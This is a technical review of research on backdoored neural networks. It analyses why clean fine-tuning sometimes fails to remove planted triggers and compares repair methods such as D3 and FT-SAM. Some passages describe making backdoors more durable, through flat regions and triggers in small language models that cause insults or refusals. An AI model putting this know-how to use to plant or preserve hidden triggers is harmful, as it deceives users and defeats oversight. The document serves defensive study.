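The gradient of the clean loss is 2(a − 1) for a and zero for b. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step of fine-tuning reduces the error in a by 2%. The error falls from 0.2 at the start to 0.027 after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000, while b stays at exactly 1.

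Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, regardless of the data. With a typical weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies b by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995. After 10,000 steps b has fallen only to about 0.95, and it would take about 71,000 steps to reach 0.7. A defender who has 2,500 images and trains in batches of 256 takes about ten steps per epoch, so 100 epochs would leave b at 0.995.

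This example has no barrier. Every point with a = 1 has a clean loss of zero, so the straight line from the backdoored solution (a = 1, b = 1) to a clean one (a = 1, b = 0) is flat. Fine-tuning could move along that line without raising the clean loss, but there is no gradient along it, so fine-tuning stays at the backdoored solution.

The learning rate matters much more in real networks than the example predicts. Sha and colleagues removed backdoors within one epoch at a learning rate of 0.1. At that rate, weight decay would reduce b only to 0.95 after 1,000 steps, which is more steps than an epoch of CIFAR-10 usually takes. So at least some real backdoors must depend on weights that clean data do change.

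### Gradients in real networks

Measurements of real gradients support only part of the argument. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a PreAct-ResNet18 with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all clean. The ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and most weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed. They ranked that layer's 512 neurons by how much the trigger altered their activation, and compared their gradients on a batch of clean images. The gradients were very small for all the neurons, and no smaller for those most closely related to the backdoor.

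Zhu and colleagues suggest a different reason for the lack of a push. They think the network already fitted the clean images well, so fine-tuning had little left to correct. In the two-weight example, this would mean that a was already close to 1. Their repair method disturbs the weights before computing the gradients, and the gradients were then larger for neurons more closely related to the backdoor. With this method, the ASR of the same attack fell to 4.9%. Clean images can therefore push on backdoor neurons, although they did not do so at the weights the attacker supplied.

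An experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, suggests that a good fit to the clean data is not the whole explanation for why a backdoor survives fine-tuning. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images for 10 epochs, which gave it a clean accuracy of 73% and an ASR of 100%. They then trained it for 100 epochs on clean images alone. Clean accuracy rose to 91%, so the network still had a lot to learn from the clean data and its weights must have changed a good deal, but the ASR was still 100%.

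Their explanation allows the clean task and the backdoor to share weights. For small changes, the network's output on a triggered input x is roughly

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ − θ_b),

where θ_b is the network after it has learned the backdoor and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If clean training moves the weights at right angles to this gradient, the last term is zero and the output stays the same. For example, if the response to the trigger depends on the sum of two weights, training can raise one by 0.1 and lower the other by 0.1 without weakening the backdoor.

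In the experiment, however, the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients was only about 71° to 73°. Zhang and colleagues treat angles of about 70° or more as close enough to a right angle, but two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly 90° apart, so 73° is a considerable overlap. The backdoor probably survived partly because the ASR depends only on which label scores highest, and the output for a triggered image can change quite a lot before another label overtakes the attacker's.

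They also prove an upper limit on the backdoor loss after clean training, and this limit gets looser as the gradients overlap more. From this they infer that a large overlap leads to the backdoor's removal. But a looser limit permits a higher backdoor loss without guaranteeing one.

This experiment used the BadNets attack. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning removed BadNets almost completely, leaving an ASR of 1.7%. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference for BadNets between their two setups.

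Pruning also tests the original argument. If backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images, a defender can find them by their inactivity and delete them before fine-tuning, as *Fine-Pruning* proposes. Zhu and colleagues found that this method left an average ASR of 22% over ten attacks, against 39% for fine-tuning alone. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, which also tested a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data, it left 52% over seven attacks, again against 39%. For LF, an attack with a smooth trigger spread over the image, it left 21% in the first study and 99% in the second. Evidently some backdoors are not confined to neurons that are inactive on clean data.

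### Going past the fine-tuned model

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, by Wei, Liu and Zha, gives the most direct evidence on whether a barrier keeps fine-tuned models near the backdoor. They fine-tuned backdoored PreAct-ResNet18s on all the clean data available, so that a shortage of data couldn't explain the result. They then measured both losses along the straight line θ(t) from the backdoored model θ_init (t = 0) through its fine-tuned copy θ_ft (t = 1) to t = 2. A weight that fine-tuning raised from 2.0 to 2.1 would be 2.2 at t = 2.

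They tested four attacks: BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA. WaNet warps the image slightly, while Input-aware and SSBA generate a different trigger for each image. Clean loss fell steadily up to t = 1, and the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Between t = 1 and t = 2, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate (ASR) dropped, while clean loss changed little.

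The two-weight example can't produce this result, because fine-tuning didn't move b, so going further in the same direction wouldn't move it either. Suppose instead that some weights are shared, and fine-tuning takes the model from a = 1.2, b = 1 to a = 1, b = 0.8. The backdoor still works there, because b is above 0.7. At t = 2 the model has a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, and the backdoor has failed. Here clean data do give a slight push away from the backdoor, but the clean loss stops falling, and training stops, before the backdoor fails.

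Wei and colleagues write that fine-tuning "lacks the directional pressure to escape", which is much closer to the view that clean data give no push than to the confinement view. They also describe the backdoored model as trapped in a "backdoor region". This may sound like confinement, but they formally define the region as the set of weights that lie within some distance of the starting point and have a backdoor loss below a threshold. The definition doesn't require clean loss to rise at the region's edge.

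The curves are hard to reconcile with other results for the same attacks. Input-aware and WaNet both survived in the line experiment, but when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on less data, only 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the ASR fell to 1.7% for Input-aware and 17% for WaNet. In a similar setup, Zhu and colleagues found an ASR of 66% for Input-aware and 1.3% for WaNet. The line experiment is best read as showing what can happen to a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, rather than which attacks survive it.

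### Does distance alone remove a backdoor?

Wei and colleagues offer a short calculation to explain why the backdoor loss rises. They assume that the backdoored model is at a local minimum of the backdoor loss L_bd, where the gradient is zero. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near that point by a parabola, then gives

L_bd(θ(t)) − L_bd(θ_init) ≈ ½t² vᵀHv,

where v = θ_ft − θ_init is the change that fine-tuning made and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum H is positive semi-definite, which means that vᵀHv can't be negative. They conclude that the backdoor loss grows roughly with the square of t.

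The weak point is that vᵀHv can be zero. An earlier version of the paper stated that the loss "curves upwards in every direction", but a positive semi-definite Hessian also allows flat directions. In the original two-weight example, changing a does not affect the response to the trigger, so a model can move any distance along a and keep its backdoor. Networks with millions of weights probably have many such directions, so whether moving further helps remove the backdoor depends on the direction.

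The formula also fits the curves rather badly. It predicts that the backdoor loss rises four times as much by t = 2 as by t = 1. A rise of 0.01 at the fine-tuned model (t = 1) would become 0.04 at t = 2, which would hardly affect the ASR. The second-order term alone therefore can't explain a curve that is nearly flat up to t = 1 and then rises sharply.

There is a further difficulty with the assumption of a zero gradient. The attacker's training minimises a mixture of the two losses, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 if 10% of the images are poisoned. At a minimum of the mixture,

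0.9∇L_clean + 0.1∇L_bd = 0.

If the backdoor gradient is zero, the clean gradient must be zero too, so fine-tuning has no gradient to follow. If the clean gradient isn't zero, the backdoor gradient is nine times as large and points the opposite way, so a small step that lowers the clean loss raises the backdoor loss. Real training never reaches an exact minimum, so this is only a rough guide. But it fits what Zhu and colleagues measured, since a network that has learned both tasks well has small gradients on both. The published version of the paper presents the Taylor argument only as a conceptual aid and leaves a more rigorous analysis to future work.

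### Distance-driven detoxification

Wei and colleagues turned the observation into a repair method, distance-driven detoxification (D3). In its ideal form, it looks for the model farthest from the backdoored one whose clean loss stays within a limit ε:

maximise d(θ, θ_init), subject to L_clean(θ) ≤ ε.

Enforcing this limit exactly would be expensive, so D3 instead minimises

−d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ · max(0, L_clean(θ) − ε).

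The first term rewards distance. The second is a penalty that applies only when the clean loss exceeds ε, and λ sets its weight. In the main experiments, ε was 0.1, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 90%, and λ was 10.

The subscript s marks a chosen group of weights. All the weights can change during training, but the distance term covers only this group, because pushing the whole network away from its starting point with so little clean data would lead to overfitting. Wei and colleagues chose the linear layers, which in a PreAct-ResNet18 is only the final layer of 512 by 10 weights. They also tried ten different layers one at a time, and D3 removed the backdoors with each. Choosing one of the last three layers preserved accuracy best. The middle layers did worse, perhaps because they perform much of the feature extraction on clean images.

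After each step, D3 also rescales the chosen weights to their original norm (overall size). Without this constraint, D3 could increase the distance just by multiplying the final layer by a large number, which hardly affects which label scores highest. The constraint may have a second benefit. In the two-weight example, a model without it could move farther away by raising b from 1 to 2, without increasing the clean loss or removing the backdoor. With the norm fixed, the only distant points that keep a near 1 have a negative b, where the backdoor doesn't work.

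On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images poisoned and 5% of the training data available for repair, D3 gave these results:

| Attack | ASR before repair | Fine-tuning, clean accuracy | Fine-tuning, ASR | D3, clean accuracy | D3, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 90.0% | 1.5% | 90.8% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 92.8% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 89.7% | 93.5% | 17.1% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
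| LF | 99.3% | 92.4% | 78.4% | 92.4% | 1.3% |
| Input-aware | 98.3% | 93.1% | 1.7% | 93.0% | 0.1% |
| SIG | 98.3% | 90.8% | 2.4% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| SSBA | 97.9% | 92.1% | 74.8% | 91.9% | 0.8% |

SIG lays a wave pattern over images without changing their labels. D3 removed every backdoor, including three that fine-tuning left largely intact, and its average clean accuracy was 0.2 points below fine-tuning's. It takes little more computing time than fine-tuning. D3 also lowered the attack success rate of HiddenKiller, an attack on text classifiers that uses sentence structure as its trigger, from 89% on one dataset and 97% on another to about 1%.

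Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects such a repair and trains the backdoored model into a flatter region, where the loss changes more slowly with distance. In the strongest version of this attack, BadNets had an ASR of 71% after fine-tuning and 1.2% after D3.

D3 loses more clean accuracy on other networks. On VGG19, it reduced the clean accuracy of the BadNets model from 90.4% to 87.3% and left Blended with an ASR of 6.3%. Another method, SAU, which constructs artificial triggers and trains the network to resist them, left a lower ASR than D3 for four of the seven attacks on that network, but its average clean accuracy was also lower. On a vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, D3 lost between 1.8 and 2.8 points of clean accuracy. D3's results also depend on λ. With λ at 40 instead of 10, it left Blended with an ASR of 23% on CIFAR-10.

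### Is there a barrier?

If the backdoor survived because fine-tuning couldn't cross a barrier in clean loss, we would expect a barrier on the way to a model with a weaker backdoor. The line experiment found models with much weaker backdoors just past the fine-tuned one, and no barrier before them. Under Neyshabur and colleagues' definition, the loss has to rise when one extends a line out of a basin, so a model at t = 2 whose clean loss has hardly changed is probably still in the basin. If so, fine-tuning can stay in its starting basin, as the confinement view says, without that being why the backdoor survives. Training stops at t = 1 because the clean loss has stopped falling.

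The small change in clean loss, however, doesn't require the line to follow an unusually flat direction. If the clean loss along the line is roughly a parabola with its lowest point at t = 1, it must be about the same at t = 2 as at t = 0, where it was already low. It is more informative that the backdoor weakens so close to the start.

A defender of confinement could reply that the backdoor has only been weakened. Wei and colleagues tested four attacks on one architecture, and a barrier might still lie between the models with weakened backdoors and fully clean ones. The success of D3 doesn't exclude this, because its distance term could be strong enough to push a network over a barrier that ordinary fine-tuning can't cross. Wei and colleagues compare the weights of the D3 models with the originals, but don't report the clean loss on the line between them. Measuring that loss would test for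 a barrier much better than the extended line does, since the D3 models have lost their backdoors and kept most of their accuracy.

Raising the penalty on clean loss, λ, from 1 to 40 increased Blended's ASR from 0.1% to 23% and clean accuracy from 90.2% to 92.8%. The heavier penalty would have made no difference if removing the backdoor left clean loss unchanged, as in the two-weight example, so moving away from this backdoor evidently raises clean loss. A barrier could explain this, but so could a gentle slope.

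*PBP* (2024), a repair method for malware classifiers, disturbs the weights before fine-tuning, partly because models fine-tuned on clean data alone often converge back to the backdoored function. This observation is the hardest to explain by a missing push. In the two-weight example, if something lowered b to 0.5, clean training would leave it there. If a model does return, the clean data must be pushing it towards the backdoor, as they would in a basin whose lowest point has the backdoor. Alternatively, these models may never have lost the backdoor and only recovered their accuracy.

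## The view that the backdoor region is narrow and fine-tuning often leaves it

The confinement view and the view that clean data give no push are meant to explain why fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor, but it often succeeds. Another view holds that success is the normal case because an ordinary backdoor works only in a small region of weight space around the attacker's solution, and the modest changes that fine-tuning makes are often enough to break it. A backdoor survives if its region is wide compared with the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights.

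### Width and drift

Suppose the backdoor loss is zero at the attacker's solution and then rises as

L_bd = ½hd²,

where d is the drift, meaning the distance the weights have moved, and h is the curvature. Suppose also that the backdoor fails once this loss reaches 1, at which point the model gives the attacker's label a probability of about 37%. The backdoor then survives any drift up to √(2/h). When h is 2, that limit is 1.0. When h is 200, it is only 0.1.

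Fine-tuning that moves the weights by 0.3 would raise the backdoor loss to 0.09 in the first case, and the model would still give the attacker's label a probability of 91%. In the second case, the loss would rise to 9 and the probability would fall to about 0.01%. This calculation doesn't involve the clean loss, which could be flat the whole way.

In a real network the curvature depends on the direction of travel. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues give a more general version, which says that the loss rises by at most

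½λ_max‖θ_F − θ_B‖².

Here θ_B is the backdoored model, θ_F is its fine-tuned copy, and λ_max is the largest curvature in any direction. The formula comes from the same Taylor expansion that Wei and colleagues used for D3, and it also assumes a gradient of about zero at the starting point.

Because this is an upper limit, a small λ_max means that a small drift can't harm the backdoor much, as far as the approximation holds. But a large λ_max doesn't mean that the backdoor will fail, since fine-tuning may move in directions where the loss is flat. Suppose a model has a curvature of 200 in one direction and none in the others, and drifts by 1.0. If the drift's component along the sharp direction is 0.05, the backdoor loss rises to only 0.25. If it is 0.2, the loss rises to 4 and the backdoor is gone.

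### From a backdoored network to a clean one

Pham and colleagues trained backdoored ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They poisoned 10% of the training images with the BadNets trigger, a three-by-three-pixel square at the bottom right. They then interpolated in a straight line from the backdoored network to its fine-tuned copy and measured loss and accuracy on clean and triggered test images along that line.

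Clean loss and clean accuracy stayed about the same along the line on both datasets. The backdoor loss rose gradually, and the ASR fell to nearly zero at the fine-tuned end.

Their wider tests show how much this depends on the learning rate. They fine-tuned for 50 epochs on 5% of the training images, which they had kept out of the original training. The table also includes ImageNet-10, a set of about 10,000 training images in ten classes taken from ImageNet:

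| Dataset and attack | Before, clean accuracy | Before, ASR | Rate 0.005, clean accuracy | Rate 0.005, ASR | Rate 0.01, clean accuracy | Rate 0.01, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 91.5% | 99.6% | 90.2% | 14.1% | 88.7% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 91.6% | 100% | 91.1% | 58.3% | 89.8% | 8.5% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 96.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 97.2% | 3.1% |
| GTSRB, Blended | 96.7% | 100% | 97.2% | 52.7% | 96.5% | 1.9% |
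| ImageNet-10, BadNets | 89.7% | 99.4% | 73.3% | 6.7% | 51.4% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-10, Blended | 89.1% | 99.7% | 72.4% | 2.9% | 59.0% | 6.9% |

The most striking case is traffic signs with a BadNets trigger, where doubling the learning rate cut the ASR from 93% to 3% and barely changed clean accuracy. The width calculation suggests how this could happen. If doubling the rate roughly doubled the drift, the backdoor loss would quadruple, say from 0.5 to 2.0, and the probability of the attacker's label would fall from 61% to 14%. This is only an illustration, because Pham and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved.

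On CIFAR-10, BadNets was easier to remove than Blended. This is consistent with the D3 experiments, where BadNets was the only attack that faded before the fine-tuned model was reached. But on GTSRB at the lower rate, BadNets was harder to remove than Blended. If width decides the outcome, it must depend on the dataset and the network as well as the attack. Network design mattered for Blended on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning at 0.01 left an ASR of 52% in a ResNet-20, a smaller network, and 10% in a VGG-16.

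### A clean solution in the same basin

Because the line is flat, no barrier in clean loss separates the fine-tuned network, which has no working backdoor, from the backdoored one. So a backdoor-free solution can lie in the same clean-data basin as the backdoored solution, and ordinary fine-tuning can reach it.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the confinement view, in which every solution that fine-tuning can reach inside the basin also has the backdoor. It fits the weaker claim that fine-tuning stays in its starting basin fairly well, but staying in the basin doesn't guarantee keeping the backdoor. The evidence covers only one attack and one architecture on two datasets, so it can't rule out that other backdoors are present in every solution fine-tuning can reach.

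GTSRB is a better example than CIFAR-10, because clean accuracy rose slightly on GTSRB but fell by about three points on CIFAR-10 at the learning rate that removed the backdoor. ImageNet-10 doesn't support the argument. The defender had only about 500 images there, and fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 removed most of the BadNets backdoor but also cut clean accuracy from 90% to 51%, so the network had left the region where it worked well.

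The result also bears on the curvatures that Karim and colleagues measured in backdoored networks, which suggested that a learning rate of 0.01 would move a network out of its starting valley. The network may leave that sharp valley but stay within a much broader low-loss region. There would then be no loss barrier on the straight line between its old and new positions.

It is unclear why fine-tuning works so much better here than in other studies. With the same learning rate (0.01) and the same share of the CIFAR-10 data (5%), Zhu and colleagues found that Blended kept an ASR of 82%, while Pham and colleagues found 8.5%. The networks differ slightly, and Zhu and colleagues trained for twice as many epochs, which if anything should have removed more of the backdoor.

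A more likely reason is the choice of clean images. Zhu and colleagues suppose that their network had already fitted its fine-tuning images during the original training, while Pham and colleagues used images that their network had never seen. A network makes more errors on unfamiliar images, so they produce larger gradients and more drift. Neither group tested this explanation, but an easy test would be to fine-tune copies of one backdoored network on each kind of image.

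### Sharp regions in small language models

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, make the same diagnosis for language models. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. They planted backdoors that produced an insult or a refusal to help in response to a fixed phrase, a single word or a topic of conversation. They then fine-tuned the models on trigger-free data for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, solving school mathematics problems or following general instructions.

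Many of the backdoors did not survive. To find out why, Zhao, Xie and colleagues shifted the backdoored models' weights by controlled amounts in two perpendicular directions and measured the backdoor loss at each point. They found that ordinary poisoning often leaves a model in "a narrow and sharp basin" of backdoor loss. They concluded that even a modest drift during later fine-tuning can move the model out of this basin. Chen, Dong and colleagues found in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) that general capabilities can hold up over a large region of weight space, so the model may keep its other abilities when it leaves the backdoor basin.

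A map of two directions covers very little of a space with a billion dimensions. Zhao, Xie and colleagues themselves hold that backdoor behaviour is usually concentrated in a few highly sensitive directions. If so, a backdoor's survival depends largely on whether fine-tuning moves the weights in those directions. The best test would measure the backdoor loss along the path that fine-tuning takes, as Pham and colleagues did for image classifiers.

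How a defender updates the weights could matter for the same reason. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) looks at LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The paper concludes that full fine-tuning removes backdoors more effectively because it overwrites the poisoned weights directly. LoRA can also change the model in fewer directions, so it may more often miss the ones on which the backdoor depends.

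Sharpness also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, with a loss of ½(uv − 1)², computes the same function at u = 1, v = 1 as at u = 10, v = 0.1. The curvature along v is u², so the second setting is 100 times sharper in that direction. The gradient with respect to v is also larger there for the same error, so training would move v further. The measured width of a region therefore predicts little about whether fine-tuning will leave it, unless we also measure how far the weights move.

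The view also needs such measurements to avoid circularity. Some text models and language-model agents kept nearly all of their backdoors after clean fine-tuning. Saying that those backdoors occupied wide regions, and that the ones in Qwen3 and Llama occupied narrow ones, explains nothing if survival is the only evidence of width. The view makes a testable prediction only if researchers measure the width before fine-tuning.

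### Testing width as a cause

Pham and colleagues found that backdoors placed in wider regions lasted longer under later fine-tuning, and so did Zhao, Xie and colleagues. This is evidence that width helps cause survival rather than merely correlating with it.

For the image classifiers, the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Pham and colleagues report that greater flatness alone, in otherwise conventional training, made backdoors more durable "only in some cases". For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it raised the ASR after plain fine-tuning from 14% to 29% at a learning rate of 0.005. At 0.01, fine-tuning removed the backdoor either way, leaving an ASR of 1.8% without the added flatness and 3.1% with it.

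The models whose backdoors lasted much better also had much smaller gradients on clean data when fine-tuning began than conventionally backdoored models did. They may have kept their backdoors partly because their weights moved less. In the formula ½hd², a smaller d protects the backdoor just as a smaller h does, and the experiments changed both at once. Small clean gradients would also explain the backdoors' survival under the no-push view, so these results can't cleanly distinguish the two views.

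### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

FT-SAM, a repair method that Zhu and colleagues published in 2023, also takes sharpness into account. It replaces plain fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains the model towards weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. FT-SAM is designed to flatten the clean loss, whereas the width account describes a narrow region of low backdoor loss, which FT-SAM does not measure.

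The method solves

min over w of max over ε of L_clean(w + ε),

where w is the weights and ε is a shift of limited size. Each training step has two parts. The first finds the shift that raises the clean loss most on a batch of images. The second computes the gradient at the shifted weights, then goes back to the original weights and applies that gradient there.

Suppose the loss is ½λw², the learning rate times λ is 0.5, and the network is almost at the bottom of the valley, at w = 0.001. Plain fine-tuning would move it by 0.0005. If SAM first shifts the network uphill by 0.1, the gradient is taken at w = 0.101, and the step is 0.0505, about a hundred times as long. This step takes the network to the other side of the valley. SAM therefore keeps moving a network that has already fitted its clean data, while plain fine-tuning would almost stop.

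FT-SAM also gives larger weights larger shifts. The formula for the shift is

ε = ρT²∇L / ‖T∇L‖,

where T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights and ρ sets the overall size. If two weights have the same gradient but one is 20 times as large, it receives a shift 400 times as large. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because neurons that respond strongly to a trigger tended to have large weights in the backdoored networks they examined.

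Plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 left an average ASR of 39%, but results varied widely, with five of the ten attacks ending below 11% and four above 65%. FT-SAM lowered the average to 2.5%, with equally good clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM left an average ASR of 1.2% over eight attacks, compared with 42% for plain fine-tuning, but clean accuracy was 52% instead of 56%. Even with only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, FT-SAM left the Blended attack with an ASR of 3%, compared with 88% for plain fine-tuning.

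Zhu and colleagues changed their explanation of why plain fine-tuning falls short. In their preprint, they wrote that backdoor neurons "fail to escape the local minimum", which implies that the neurons are trapped. In the published version, they wrote that fine-tuning perturbs those neurons "only slightly". The second description is closer to the evidence, since they had not measured the loss around the supposed minimum.

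Zhu and colleagues think FT-SAM works because it shrinks neurons with large weights. It reduced the neurons' weight norms (the overall size of each neuron's weights), and reduced them most in the neurons that responded most strongly to the trigger. The norms also became more even, so Zhu and colleagues argue that a few neurons could no longer dominate the network's decisions. This explanation is reasonable, but the shrinking and the loss of the backdoor happened together, and they didn't test whether shrinking the neurons by some other means would be enough to remove the backdoor.

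Greater drift could also explain the result. Zhu and colleagues found that larger shifts produced larger gradients, and that small shifts could leave the Blended and LF backdoors partly in place. A comparison by Pham and colleagues on conventionally backdoored ResNet18s is consistent with this explanation. At a learning rate of 0.005, SAM fine-tuning left Blended with an ASR of 33% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on GTSRB, while plain fine-tuning left 58% and 53%. Doubling the learning rate for plain fine-tuning reduced these to 8.5% and 1.9%, so for this attack a larger step removed more of the backdoor than the search for flatness did.

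## Does a straight low-loss path mean that two models work the same way?

The confinement view infers that a fine-tuned network still relies on the same features, including the trigger, because a straight path of low clean loss usually joins it to its starting point. The conjecture by Lubana and colleagues does not support this inference. It says that two models work differently if no such path joins them, but not that they work the same way if one does.

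### The conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models with no straight low-loss path between them must differ in mechanism. This is equivalent to saying that two models with the same mechanism always have such a path. The confinement view depends on the converse, that two models with such a path always have the same mechanism. The conjecture doesn't imply this, because it allows two models to have such a path and still differ in mechanism.

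The workshop abstract, *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, stated that "linearly-connected modes are mechanistically similar". The full paper's formal claim is the converse, that mechanistically similar models are linearly connected. Its closing discussion accepts that models with different mechanisms may also be linearly connected, but its summary of findings calls such exceptions "primarily theoretical".

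Some experiments support the second claim. Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images with and without the box cue, and found no straight low-loss path between the two kinds of network, even after reordering the neurons. But separately trained networks often have a barrier between them anyway, so the difference in mechanism may not have caused this one. Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence, because the networks that stayed connected to their starting point also kept relying on the cue. This pattern comes from one family of experiments and doesn't rule out exceptions.

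### Two inputs that always agree

Linear regression gives a simple exception. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data both inputs always equal y. The weights (1, 0) fit the data perfectly by using only the first input, and the weights (0, 1) fit them perfectly by using only the second. A mixture of the two has weights (1 − t, t) and predicts

(1 − t)y + ty = y,

so the loss is zero everywhere on the line. Now suppose the inputs disagree, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The first model predicts 1, the second predicts −1, and the mixtures predict 1 − 2t. By Lubana and colleagues' own definition, these are different mechanisms, because each model is invariant to changes in an input that the other depends on.

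A backdoor is a slightly different case, since the trigger is absent from the clean data rather than redundant. But in the earlier model with two weights, one of which matters only when the trigger is present, a flat line also joins the backdoored solution to a clean one.

The same thing can happen in a network with many layers. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) study large regions of weight space where a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant. In their simplest construction, they add a matrix A to a layer's weights, with Ah = 0 for every input vector h that the layer receives on the dataset. The outputs of that layer and all later layers then stay the same on the dataset, however large A is.

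They don't discuss backdoors, but the construction applies directly to the bright-pixel trigger that Gu and colleagues put in the normally dark corner of MNIST digits. In a fully connected network, the weights leading from those pixels are multiplied by zero on every clean image. Gradually shrinking these weights to zero would move the network in a straight line to a version that can't detect the trigger, without changing the clean loss at any point.

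Such exact constructions covered at most 7% of the dimensions of the second and third hidden layers in Lanzillotta and Hofmann's trained networks. When they included other changes to a single layer that leave the outputs unchanged, for example because a neuron is inactive on the relevant images, the share rose to between 16% and 64%. These other changes preserve the outputs only while they are too small to switch neurons on or off. Networks that agree on one dataset can therefore differ in many ways on other inputs.

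Networks on a low-loss line can differ even on ordinary data, because the loss reduces all of a network's outputs to one number. For example, two networks can both give the correct label a probability of 90% but divide the other 10% quite differently. In a preliminary experiment on small MNIST networks, Lanzillotta and Hofmann copied partly trained networks and finished training the copies with the data in different orders. Along the lines between copies, test loss and error could stay low while the outputs changed noticeably.

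### The reply from complexity

Lubana and colleagues raise the regression case themselves, and their reply is that two mechanisms in a trained network need to be of similar complexity to be linearly connected. If one is much more complex than the other, there should be a barrier between them. They prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of N neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

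Here wⱼ is the set of incoming weights of neuron j, and every output weight is fixed at 1/N. The data contain several features that each predict the label perfectly. In the simplest kind of feature, a single threshold separates the two classes. In a more complex feature, the classes alternate along a line. Apart from scaling and noise, the paper's example of complexity 4 has class 1 at −2, 0 and 2, and class 0 at −1 and 1.

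The proof assumes that every network on the line has exactly zero loss, so the output for each training example is constant along the line. Each neuron's contribution either changes at a constant rate or bends upwards where the neuron switches on or off. Because all the output weights are positive, these bends can't cancel, so a constant output means no neuron switches. Matching neurons must therefore be active on the same examples in both networks.

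Lubana and colleagues then use an earlier result that gradient descent learns only the simplest feature that predicts the label. Finally, they argue that neurons detecting features of different complexity are active on different shares of the examples, so no reordering of the neurons can match them and no straight zero-loss path can exist.

They also tested this by training networks with 512 hidden neurons on 50,000 artificial examples. A straight low-loss path could join two networks that relied on the same feature, although their neurons had to be reordered first if that feature was the complex one. No such path joined networks that relied on features of different complexity.

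The proof depends on the output weights being positive. If two neurons have the same incoming weights but output weights of 1 and −1, they cancel on every example and can switch on and off along the line without changing the output, so the first step of the proof fails. But with only positive output weights, the network can't learn the complex feature properly. An average of such neurons is a convex function, so its value at 0 can't exceed the average of its values at −1 and 1. To fit the labels, it would have to equal 1 at 0, and 0 at both −1 and 1. The networks in the experiment did learn this feature, so they presumably differed from the formula, perhaps by having output weights of both signs. If so, the experiment supports the idea, but the proof doesn't cover the networks in it.

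Another gap is the case where two mechanisms are equally complex. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this case but consider it "practically not feasible", because gradient descent learns both features when two equally simple ones predict the label. In the regression example, training from (0, 0) gives both weights the same gradient and ends at (½, ½), so neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) would arise. This assumes that both features are available from the start of training, which can fail when an attacker trains one model on data with a trigger and someone else trains another on data without it.

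More importantly, the argument is about two models that solve the same dataset using different features, both present in the data. A backdoored network and a clean one may use the same features on clean data and differ only in how they respond to a trigger that those data don't contain. On triggered data scored against the attacker's label, the clean network has a high loss, so it doesn't solve that dataset. Even if mechanisms of unequal complexity always have a barrier between them, we therefore have no reason to expect a barrier in the clean loss between these two networks.

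### Flat lines between backdoored and clean models

Experiments with real backdoors suggest that flat lines of this kind exist. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned one copy of its image network on clean data and another on poisoned data, then moved in a straight line from the clean copy to the backdoored one. Clean accuracy stayed stable, while the ASR rose sharply. They measured accuracy instead of loss, so they could have missed a small loss barrier. They also note that their approach relies on a "linear connectivity regime", which comes from the model's size and amount of pretraining. Small networks trained from random weights may therefore behave differently.

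Moving a backdoored model's weights in a straight line can also remove almost all of the backdoor and leave a model that still works well. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored CLIP models further on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's label. The resulting change in the weights strengthens the backdoor, so they moved the original weights in the opposite direction, using a search to decide how far. Across three datasets and three attacks, this cut the ASR by about 98% or more and kept about 96% of clean accuracy on average. For WaNet on CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 99.7% to 0.04%, and clean accuracy from 88.7% to 87.6%. These figures were measured at the end of the move, so there could still be a loss barrier along the way.

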